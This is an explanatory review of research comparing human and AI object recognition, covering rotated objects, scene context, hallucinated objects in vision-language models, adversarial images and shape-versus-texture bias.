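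In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) also tested people. They showed 24 people and a range of models 51 objects, upright and rotated, without a background. For each image, the people and models chose between two labels, so guessing would be right half the time. Each person saw the images with no time limit and also briefly, followed by a mask. The brief viewings lasted 150 milliseconds for half the people and 40 milliseconds for the other half. The table gives the percentage correct.

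| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With no time limit, people took about two seconds per image and did just as well when the object was rotated. The reliability gap between people and the image networks on rotated objects was 32 points. When people could view each image for only 40 milliseconds, the gap was three points. Both comparisons used the same images and networks.

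The choice of images favoured people. Of the 96 rotated images, the researchers included 45 because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, and they based the incorrect labels on EfficientNet's predictions. But on the 51 rotated images that EfficientNet had classified correctly, the five networks averaged only 80 percent, while people with no time limit were nearly perfect. Counting only those 51 images should have helped the networks, since they tended to make the same errors as EfficientNet, so the result is good evidence of a human advantage over those networks.

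Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people use the extra time to accumulate evidence, send signals back through the visual system, or move their eyes. The improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds comes too early for eye movements to explain it. As with partly hidden objects, some of the human lead may therefore come from processing the same evidence further.

People who saw the images for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the networks, but the two groups tended to fail on different images, so viewing time does not explain everything. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognised it. People were more likely than the networks to confuse a jellyfish with a lampshade. The researchers think that people relied more on overall structure and networks more on detail, but they did not vary the two separately.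 Their 96 rotated images are also too few to measure error consistency precisely.

Humans had almost no advantage over Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ollikka and colleagues can't tell whether the model used the two labels to reconsider the image or had trained on more suitable pictures. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, but Gemini's score already rules out a general claim that machines cannot recognise objects from odd angles.

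### Expected objects that are not there

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports that scene context helped several vision-language models identify objects that fitted the scene and hindered them with objects that did not, much as Zhang and colleagues found for people. The effect varies between models. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA named 62 percent of objects correctly in full scenes and 71 percent without the background, whereas the background seemed to help InternVL.

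Because these models can answer questions, researchers can also ask them about objects that are absent. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, started with 50 questions about whether an object was in a picture. They kept the pictures and the correct answers but changed the object in each question, so that the present objects were unexpected and the absent ones plausible. For a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle in the background instead of a bat. Four models, including GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and about 60 on the new ones, on a measure that balances missed objects against false reports. Random answers would score about 50 on the new questions.

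Li and colleagues explain this much like the boat and car example, saying that the prior from the scene dominates when the evidence from the object is weak. GPT-5 missed a train in an office because trains are unlikely there, and it reported a ball on a baseball field because one would be expected. They add that training often rewards a model for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty, which encourages it to fall back on the prior.

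They also argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop, since the pictures were identical. But the questions asked about different objects, and a vehicle behind a baseball game may be harder to see than a bat. The full 2,000-question test has a similar weakness. Its unexpected objects come from the smaller half of those in each picture, and some of the absent objects it asks about resemble something present, such as a sheep when the picture shows a cow in a field. On that test, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6 and GPT-5 scored 78.6. GPT-5 answered "yes" to 42 percent of the questions, though the correct answer was "yes" for half, so it missed objects somewhat more often than it reported absent ones.

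In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) created a stronger conflict between expectation and evidence by editing 118 photographs to remove a part the object normally has, such as an aeroplane's engines. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models correctly reported the part in 93 to 98 percent of cases on the original photographs. On the edited ones, they correctly said it was not visible in 44 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of cases.

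The models were asked whether the engine was visible, so "not visible" was correct even if the engine was merely hidden. Nearly all aeroplanes have engines, so it is reasonable to believe that one exists out of view, but that belief does not excuse answering that it is visible. The errors differed in seriousness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "hard to see" for 40 percent of the edited photographs and "clearly visible" for 16 percent, while Qwen 3.5 Flash chose "clearly visible" for 52 percent.

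Guo and colleagues then told the models that an object detector had failed to find the part. This raised most of the scores, but only one model exceeded 80 percent. Results changed little when three of the models could crop the image and adjust its contrast, or when GPT-5.2 reasoned more. The researchers present their small collection as a diagnostic test, not a ranking, and they did not test the leading models of late 2026.

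Neither *ORIC* nor *MissingBench-Verified* establishes a human advantage. Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand and found problems with 2 percent. Guo and colleagues inspected every edited photograph. People can evidently determine the correct answers when they examine the pictures carefully, but these checks don't measure how often someone seeing the questions for the first time would report an engine that wasn't there.

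Such errors may arise after a model has extracted the right visual evidence. *NoLan* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5, an older model that joins an image encoder to a language model. When the whole model reported an absent object, the encoder alone could still judge accurately whether the object was there. The language model had apparently relied more on what usually appears in text than on what the encoder had detected. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) proposes that a model's own earlier words can have a similar effect, so a caption that mentions a fork might go on to mention a knife. Training the encoder to look at the same parts of an image as people do would not correct such errors.

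## Errors that people share, and errors that only people make

The first premise is that people rarely make the errors that models make. Adversarial examples seem to support this, but the best-known one doesn't test it. In that example, a slight alteration makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, while nobody sees a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the alteration is smaller than one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. A screen can't display it, so people never had a chance to be fooled. To find out whether people share the weakness, researchers need alterations that people can see.

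### Altered pictures at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten masks of 20 milliseconds each. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

Researchers can calculate how changing a pixel affects a network's answer, but not how it affects a person's. The team therefore relied on the fact that an alteration that fools several networks often fools others too. They designed each alteration to make ten convolutional networks choose the wrong answer of the two, and gave each network a filter that blurred the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People could notice changes this large, but with unlimited time they would generally still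 name the object correctly.

Such a large alteration might cause errors just by spoiling the picture. As a control, participants also saw photographs with the alteration turned upside down, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the object. Two networks that were not used to design the alterations changed their answers on fewer than 1.5 percent of these control pictures, while the upright alterations fooled them 57 to 89 percent of the time.

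People also made more errors with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same data, estimates the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.66, so the difference was about two thirds of the typical spread in the scores. Only 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs were less accurate with the upright alterations than with the control.

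In a further test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". If the alteration only made the picture worse, they should have picked each answer about equally often. For all three pairs of categories, they picked the favoured answer significantly more than half the time.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people given more time resist the alterations because signals can then loop back through the visual system. They also consider that people may remain vulnerable, and that these alterations fail because the networks used to make them have no such loops. An alteration designed for a brain might cause far more errors, but no one knows how to make one. The experiment therefore measures only how far people share these networks' weaknesses, not how vulnerable people are in general.

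The time limit may also matter less than the study's title implies. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test online without a time limit, people got 13.5 percent of the altered pictures wrong and 8.9 percent of the controls. They acknowledge that the upright alterations may cover useful parts of the animal, which could explain some of the errors in the timed test too. This objection applies less to the aeroplane test, because covering part of an aeroplane should not make it look more like a dog than a cat.

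### A shared sensitivity that is far from equal

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller alterations, between 2 and 16 levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. Just under 400 people took part in each of three experiments. They saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named object.

The third of these gives the clearest evidence. The photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the sharper or the more distorted picture would be right on one question and wrong on the other, so such a habit can't produce the result.

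Averaged over all sizes of alteration, about 56 percent of people's choices matched those predicted from the networks' scores. At the smallest size, 52 percent matched, which was still reliably above chance because so many people took part. For a network that was not used to design the alterations, 85.3 percent matched.

To compare the two, suppose that an observer follows the alteration on some share s of the trials and guesses on the rest. Then:

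share of predicted choices = s + (1 − s) / 2

The 52 percent for people gives an s of 4 percent, and the 85.3 percent for the network gives about 71 percent. Some participants may not have been paying attention, which would pull their score towards 50 percent. But even if people had ignored half the pictures, they would have made the predicted choice on only 54 percent of the others, giving an s of 8 percent for those.

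So people and networks share a sensitivity, but the networks' is many times stronger. The overlap counts against the idea that they rely on entirely separate evidence. Veerabadran and colleagues think that both pick up subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Convolutional networks and transformers both predicted people's choices, so the similarity probably doesn't depend on one design being more like the brain. The similarity is also loose, since the correlation between how strongly an image swayed people and how strongly it swayed an uninvolved network was between 0.13 and 0.29 across the three experiments.

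This adds little to the human error rate. Someone who finds one omelette slightly more cat-like than another would still correctly call both omelettes. When people classified single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors, even at the largest of these sizes. Sensitivity matters more in the network because it is strong enough to change the network's classification.

### Guessing what a machine will answer

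Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked instead whether people can predict a machine's mistakes. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. Across eight experiments with 1,800 people, the pictures included coloured static, altered digits, abstract patterns that a network labels as objects, and photographs with a small adversarial patch in one corner.

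Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people matched the machine's labels more often than chance, which was 88 percent in the test with 48 possible labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this is a poor measure of how much people and networks agree. Chance was one match in 48, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing, as did half of those with exactly one. By that method, about 45 percent of people who guessed at random would count as agreeing with the machine. The table gives the average percentage of matches, which Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the original data.

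| Pictures | Options | Matches with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label and a random one | 74.2 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first and second choices | 61.6 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Abstract patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Coloured static | Eight pictures for one label | 29.0 | 12.5 |
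| Altered digits | Nine digits | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a corner patch | Network's label and a random one | 73.5 | 50 |
| Altered 3D objects | Network's label and a random one | 59.6 | 50 |

People beat chance in every row, which supports Zhou and Firestone's basic finding. But none of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the network on at least half of the patterns. On 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. Much of the overall agreement came from a few patterns, such as "chainlink fence", which looks like a chainlink fence.

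Dujmović and colleagues then changed the answer options. A network had labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, "volcano" with more than 99 percent confidence. When the other options were random, people could often pick "volcano" easily because few of the others were orange and glowing. The researchers replaced the random options with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten such pictures, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8 percent with random options to 28.5 percent with similar ones, where guessing would give 25 percent.

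The researchers picked those rival labels by eye to be tempting, so 28.5 percent is no better an estimate of typical agreement than the higher figure. The contrast with the network is still informative. The orange curve was enough for people to narrow down the possibilities, but the network, which had all of these labels among its 1,000 categories, was almost certain of one.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which pictures were chosen. For each of the same ten categories, the researchers compared the pattern that other people had rated most like the object with the one rated least like it. The network was equally confident about both, but people's agreement with it was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second. For new static-like images designed to fool AlexNet or ResNet-18, agreement was at chance, and no single image was significantly above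 chance.

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether images that fool many networks are more likely to contain something that people recognise too. They used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When the rival labels were tempting, two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90 percent of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10 percent of the time. People agreed with one another more than with the networks.

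Even if people guessed the machine's label every time, that would not show that they make the same error. One of the corner patches made a network label a subway train a milk can. A participant who guesses "milk can" still sees a train. The instructions rule out "train", so the participant looks for something in the picture that might have led a machine to the label "milk can". Similarly, many people can guess which wrong answer a child will give to a sum without being tempted to give it themselves.

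Zhou and Firestone describe this as the difference between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. An ordinary classifier can only choose from its list of labels, so it can't express this distinction. They note that the sticker that makes networks label a banana as a toaster does look rather like a toaster. So a person and a network may both respond to the resemblance, but only the network gives "toaster" as the name of the main object.

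The test that used the question "What is this?" came closer to measuring what people see, because the question didn't mention a machine. But participants still had to pick one of 48 objects, so they could not answer "a pattern of lines".

### The giant toothbrush

People also make errors that some models avoid. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues, 2017), 60 students searched computer-generated scenes for a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. They had one second to look at each scene before saying whether it contained the object. Half of the scenes contained it. In a third of those, the object was three or four times its normal size but still in its usual place.

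People missed the enlarged objects more often, even though these should have been easier to see. For objects that most other people could name on a plain background, the miss rate rose from 16 percent at normal size to 29 percent when enlarged. When the researchers enlarged the whole scene along with the toothbrush, people found it almost every time. The toothbrush was the same physical size in both cases, so people had missed it because it was out of proportion to everything around it.

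Miguel Eckstein, quoted in UC Santa Barbara's *In Plain Sight*, says that people miss a giant object because "your brain automatically ignores it". Eye-movement recordings support him. Even when people looked directly at the object, they missed 24 percent of the giant ones and 12 percent of the normal-sized ones, so the difference can't be due to where they looked.

Three detectors (Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO) did not give the giant objects lower probabilities than the normal ones. But ignoring proportion caused a different kind of mistake. Faster R-CNN gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near a person's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times as large as the hand. People who saw such pictures for one second rarely made that mistake.

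Eckstein and colleagues argue that people use the scene to work out how large an object should be, and quickly dismiss anything of the wrong size. The reasoning is similar to that in the boat and car example, but with a prior for size instead of place. The rule saves time and prevents false alarms in ordinary rooms, where objects are usually the expected size. People also seemed to adjust it, because the difference in their performance on giant and normal objects shrank in the last block of trials.

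This is good evidence that people and detectors use different strategies and that the difference affects errors on both sides, but it does not show how large the reliability gap is. The researchers tested the detectors on only 12 of the scenes that people had searched, plus 31 others, and compared the detectors' probabilities with the share of people who found the object. They also chose the keyboard and four similar pictures because Faster R-CNN had failed on them, so these pictures cannot show how common such failures are.

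A similar caution applies to *Ultra-rapid object categorization in real-world scenes with top-down manipulations*, which reports that Faster R-CNN recognised all five of the images that people missed most often.

Whether a model avoids human search errors depends on what its designers built it to do. In *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?*, detectors got the maximum score regardless of how many items the display contained, because their designers had built them to find every object. A classifier that gives one label to a whole image had more human-like limits when the researchers adapted it to the same task.

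### Dog breeds and everyday objects

Altered pictures and giant toothbrushes are deliberately strange. On ordinary photographs, how people compare with machines depends partly on which people are tested and what counts as an error. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year on both problems for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020).

The ImageNet challenge counted an answer as correct if any of a model's five guesses matched the official label. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a model could be marked correct by listing them all, even if it couldn't tell them apart. Allowing only one guess can mark a correct answer wrong, because a photograph labelled "desk" may also show a screen and a mug. The researchers reviewed 182,597 predictions from 72 models and found that 18 percent of the ImageNet pictures had more than one correct label. They then accepted any correct label.

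Five of the researchers learned the 1,000 categories, with a 400-page guide to the finer distinctions. Over 28 days, each labelled 1,000 pictures from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers collected by nearly the same procedure. The table gives the percentage correct.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| FixRes, a leading model in 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 |
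| Least accurate person | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Most accurate person | 97.3 | 96.7 |

On the original pictures, the leading model was more accurate than two of the five people and close to the other three. On the newer pictures, which had a slightly different distribution, all five people were more accurate than the model. The people's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between the two sets, while the models' accuracy fell by five to eight points. Three of the five people had seen the pictures months before, while preparing the correct labels, but the accuracy of the other two was just as stable.

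People made more of their mistakes on animals, especially the 118 breeds of dog. Confusing two terriers mostly shows a lack of knowledge about terriers, and an ordinary person without the participants' training would confuse many more. People did best on inanimate objects, the group that includes road signs, chairs and buses. On the 590 categories of objects, the best person scored more than 99 percent on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the best network scored 95 percent on the first and 89 percent on the second.

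These figures describe people who had trained for the task and had plenty of time, and models from 2020 or earlier. Later reviews of the remaining mistakes, including *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), again used human judgments to separate real errors from disputed labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that one such review found nearly half of the supposed errors were valid alternative answers. Yet even for the most advanced models, people could readily identify about 40 percent of the supposed errors as mistakes. A benchmark can therefore make a model look worse than it is, even when the model still makes errors that would surprise a careful person.

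### Time, attention and task

The first premise needs qualifying. People rarely misname a familiar object when they have time to look at it, know where it is, and can name it in their own words. Under those conditions, small adversarial alterations that change a network's answer hardly ever change a person's.

People's advantage over networks shrinks when they have less time to look, more for some kinds of picture than others. At 40 milliseconds, people were barely ahead of networks on rotated objects. At 63 milliseconds, adversarial alterations raised people's error rate by a few points, while the same kind of alteration fooled most networks most of the time. Viewing time can therefore account for much of the gap on unusual poses, but much less of the gap on adversarial examples.

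Attention matters even when an object is large and in plain view. Many of the tests of hidden and misplaced objects marked the object with a box or showed it alone, so people didn't have to search for it, but a driver has to find the sign first. If people miss things that don't fit their expectations of a scene, they may also overlook a real stop sign in a strange place, and a test that marks the sign would not reveal that error.

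The task can make people appear to agree or disagree with a network. A person who must choose between two wrong labels will sometimes choose the network's, but when free to give any answer, the same person will say "a train with a coloured square in the corner". For a stickered stop sign, what matters is whether the driver recognises it in time to act. Neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Zhou and Firestone tested that. The people in Garcia's study looked at altered signs at leisure and already had the correct name in front of them. The premise is plausible for such signs, but the evidence for it comes from experiments with cats, omelettes and subway trains. Testing it directly would mean putting people in a driving simulator, without telling them about the stickers, and recording which signs they miss.

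## Whether models rely on texture where people rely on shape

The second premise is that models make errors because they rely on different evidence in the image than people do. In its best-known version, people recognise objects by shape, while models recognise them by texture, such as fur, bark or brickwork. A sticker changes a sign's surface but usually not its outline, so it should cause more errors for an observer who relies on texture than for one who relies on shape.

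*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review, describes an early and widespread belief that networks recognise objects by shape, much as people do. On this view, the first layers detect edges, later ones combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last ones combine the parts into a car.

A network can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of an object's parts, such as a cat's ears, legs and tail. A network called BagNet scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the evidence, regardless of where each patch was. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, report that with patches of only 9 by 9 pixels, BagNet had the correct label among its five best guesses for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure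 was 86 percent, compared with 93 percent for ResNet-50, which can use the whole image. Testing whether ordinary networks also work this way requires images in which shape and texture indicate different objects.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues used a program that redraws one photograph with the surface patterns of another. In their best-known example, a cat has the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 percent, and its next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan. It had correctly identified the cat in the original photograph.

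They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. They defined texture as a pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, so a picture crammed with bottles counts as a texture although a single bottle does not.

Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, following the procedure of the 2018 tests of distorted images, and were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks classified the same 1,280 pictures. The researchers had made the pictures only from objects and textures that all four networks recognised when shown separately, so a network that answered "elephant" was not doing so because it couldn't recognise cats.

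Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, among those that follow either cue:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

If a network answers with the shape's category for 15 pictures out of 100, the texture's category for 53, and something else for 32, its shape bias is 15 / (15 + 53), or 22 percent. The table gives the actual results.

| | Decisions that followed shape (%) | Decisions that followed texture (%) |
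|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

This is strong evidence that people and these four networks use different strategies. They made nearly opposite choices on the same pictures, and neither choice was a mistake in the usual sense, because a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin has no correct label.

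Geirhos and colleagues also tested plain silhouettes and line drawings, on which people were much more accurate than the networks. They treat these results as weaker evidence because the networks had trained on photographs and had never seen such pictures, so the failures could come from that distribution shift. The conflict pictures look more like photographs, which reduces the problem.

But shape bias measures a preference between two cues, not the ability to use either. The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose another network follows shape on 19 pictures out of 100, follows texture on one, and gives an unrelated answer for the other 80. Its shape bias is 95 percent, almost the same as people's, yet it recognises the shape less than a fifth of the time. This matters because many of the conflict pictures were hard for both people and networks.

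### Pieces of an outline

A network could also use shape in a way that people would hardly recognise as such. To identify a cat, it might look for the small contours of pointed ears and a thin tail without checking that they belong to one cat-shaped body.

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes a test of VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's first answer matched the shape for only five of them. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th among the network's 1,000 labels. Random ranking would put it at about 500th, so the network did pick up some information about shape, more for rigid, man-made things than for animals.

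*Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* describes another experiment by the same team. The researchers added tiny serrations to the edges of silhouettes that networks could already classify. The networks' accuracy fell below chance, while people still recognised the objects. The serrations left the overall form intact, so the networks must have depended on the fine detail of the edges.

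Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, disturbed the overall form of animal silhouettes while keeping the local features. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for repeating psychological experiments on networks, describes two versions of the altered silhouettes. One split the animal into two adjacent pieces. The other, called "Frankenstein", distorted the arrangement of the parts but preserved most of the local contours. People did much worse on both versions than on whole animals, but networks did about as well on the Frankenstein animals as on the whole ones.

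Ignoring arrangement, as the networks seem to do with Frankenstein animals, might be useful for identifying the animal in a damaged picture. The experiment is informative because the same change impaired people's performance but not the networks', as one would expect if only people relied on the arrangement. *MindSet* adds that attempts to train networks to attend to the overall form failed, and that networks may favour local features even after training has given them a shape bias. A network can therefore follow the cat's outline rather than the elephant's skin without using the cat's overall form.

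Any closed outline can also be described as a sum of waves that run around it, which separates rough form from fine detail. In an animal's outline, a few slow waves give a rough blob with a head at one end, and faster ones add ears, toes and ragged fur. In *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, Baker, Wilder and Elder filtered the faster waves out of animal silhouettes and had 68 people sort them into nine categories. They describe people as much more sensitive than networks to the slow waves. The serrations fit this account, since they add only fast waves.

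People can also reconstruct an outline from scattered pieces. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented black-and-white pictures from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. People's accuracy ranged from about 20 to about 80 percent, but most of the networks scored just above the roughly 8 percent expected from guessing.

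These fragments resemble the visible parts of an object behind a fence. Kassaw and colleagues found that convolutional networks had particular trouble with objects seen through many small openings, possibly in part because the networks have difficulty joining pieces of contour. A preference for texture would explain this less well, because patches of the object's surface remain visible between the slats.

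### Silhouettes and small crosses

These findings also apply to newer models, though less uniformly. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a dpa-AFX news report, says the researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the picture with rows of small objects, which kept the objects' inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

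None of the models matched the human pattern of results across all these conditions. The models did worse than people whenever the silhouette was the only clue. The news reports are therefore evidence of a reliability gap on silhouettes, but they don't give its size.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the objects easily, but most of the models failed. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports that the models identified cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chainmail.

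Those answers may be more reasonable than they look, since a cat-shaped mesh of crosses does resemble chainmail and a classifier cannot answer "chainmail in the shape of a cat". People may have understood that the researchers wanted the outline. The plain silhouettes are better evidence that the models had trouble with shape, because a black interior has no texture to suggest a different answer. But silhouettes are unlike most training photographs, so the distribution shift that worried Geirhos and colleagues remains a possible cause.

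Overall, models trained on images and text together scored much more like people than ordinary image networks did, but they lost this advantage when an object's overall shape was disturbed or was all they had to go on. Training with text evidently helped with something other than overall shape. So although vision-language models come closest to people on distorted images, as reported earlier, they do not necessarily see objects as people do.

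Biyu He, quoted in ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026), points out that the models differ from people despite training on an enormous number of photographs that people took. But more photographs may not help much if nearly all of them show shape and texture together. Using fur to recognise a cat rarely leads to errors in training when the cats in the pictures have fur.

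The dpa-AFX report also connects the results to driving in fog, at dusk and past obstacles, when people rely on rough silhouettes. The experiments it describes included none of these conditions. A black cat on a white background has a sharp edge, which fog would blur, so a model's score on silhouettes may not predict how well it recognizes objects in fog.

### Why the tests disagree

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) makes the division between shape and texture look less clear-cut. Earlier tests had focused on an object's outline, so this study examined how much shading and contours inside the outline help recognition. It used computer models of objects to make 120,000 pictures from many viewpoints, replacing each object's surface with another texture.

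*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that when only the outline showed the shape, five leading networks named the shape correctly on 35 percent of trials and the texture on 27 percent. By the formula of Geirhos and colleagues, that is a shape bias of 35 / 62, or 56 percent. These networks followed shape more often than texture, so "models rely on texture" is not literally true of them. People were better than the networks at using both cues, naming the shape on 87 percent of trials when told to name shape and the texture on 56 percent when told to name texture.

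People had instructions about which cue to name and the networks did not, so it is unwise to compare their shape biases. This difference in instructions doesn't explain the gap in accuracy, though. Even counting every answer that matched either cue, the networks were right on about 62 percent of trials, while people were right on 87 percent for shape alone. The networks' main problem here was weak use of shape, more than a preference for something else.

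Some models do better when the input contains only shape. A point cloud represents an object as dots in three-dimensional space, with no surface pattern. Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way humans* (2026) describes a comparison of people with two models that recognise point clouds, one based on convolution and the other a transformer. The researchers removed points, distorted the local geometry and scrambled the objects' parts. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, as its title indicates, credits human-like results in this field to hierarchical abstraction, in which successive layers summarise larger and larger groups of points. A neural network can therefore process shape in a human-like way under the right conditions, but a car's camera does not supply a clean point cloud of a single object.

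In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) attributes much of the disagreement in this field to differences in method. That seems right, because one network can do well on a conflict test and badly on silhouette and Frankenstein tests. A conflict test measures which cue a model follows when shape and texture disagree, a silhouette test measures what it can do without texture, and a Frankenstein test measures whether it is sensitive to the arrangement of parts.

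Kayyam, who works at the chip company BrainChip, also makes the stronger claim that feed-forward convolutional networks, in which signals only travel forward, will always be biased towards texture, whatever pictures they train on, and that only new designs will fix this. Two results count against this claim. Geirhos and colleagues raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22 to 81 percent without changing its design. Doshi (2025) found that ordinary feed-forward networks, which cannot join pieces of contour after standard training, can learn to do so with further training.

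His claim is more plausible for perceiving whole objects, where the attempts that *MindSet* describes failed. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether any current design perceives whole shapes as people do, and introduce a new way to measure this.

*Low-Pass Filtering* showed that blurring the test images raises a model's shape bias. The model's weights don't change, so it must already have been able to use shape to some extent, but fine texture outweighed it. How much such a model's strategy differs from people's therefore depends partly on the image as well as on what the model has learned.

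### Does using shape make a model more reliable?

If a preference for texture causes errors, making a network use shape should remove some of them. Geirhos and colleagues tried this with a new version of ImageNet. A program repainted each photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from nearly 80,000, so an object's texture no longer indicated its category.

Networks had to use more than small patches to classify the repainted pictures well. After both networks had trained on repainted pictures, BagNet with 9-by-9-pixel patches had the right answer among its five best guesses for only 10 percent of them, compared with 79 percent for ResNet-50.

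This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81 percent. The network also performed better on almost every distortion the researchers tried, including noise and changes of contrast, although it had trained on none of them. For some distortions, networks with a higher shape bias matched or surpassed people. These results were much better than those of the networks in the 2018 tests that had trained on one kind of noise and then failed on another.

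The exception was blur, which confused the repainted network more than the ordinary one. Blur removes fine texture but leaves an object's rough form, so it should have been among the easiest distortions for a network that relied on overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail, such as sharp brushstrokes. If so, the network may have learned to use crisp edges, which is closer to what Baker and Elder found than to human vision.

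The researchers also tested several versions of ResNet-50 on classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs and used them as the basis for an object detector. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly on the first guess and the detector's score from 0 to 100.

| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Repainted pictures | 60.2 | 70.6 |
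| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Training only on repainted pictures almost quadrupled the network's shape bias, but its detection score did not improve and its accuracy on photographs fell by 16 points. Accuracy fell partly because of the distribution shift from repainted pictures to ordinary photographs, which this network had never seen. The detection score is harder to reconcile with the idea that using shape helps. It improved only when the network had trained on both repainted pictures and photographs, which suggests that variety may matter more than shape.

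The variety of the training images could also explain the robustness to noise. A network trained on objects in thousands of painting styles learns that surfaces vary, and it may learn to ignore noise for the same reason. Its greater use of shape would then be a side effect of the training, not the cause of its better scores. In 2021, Mummadi and colleagues questioned whether shape bias produces robustness to corruptions such as noise.

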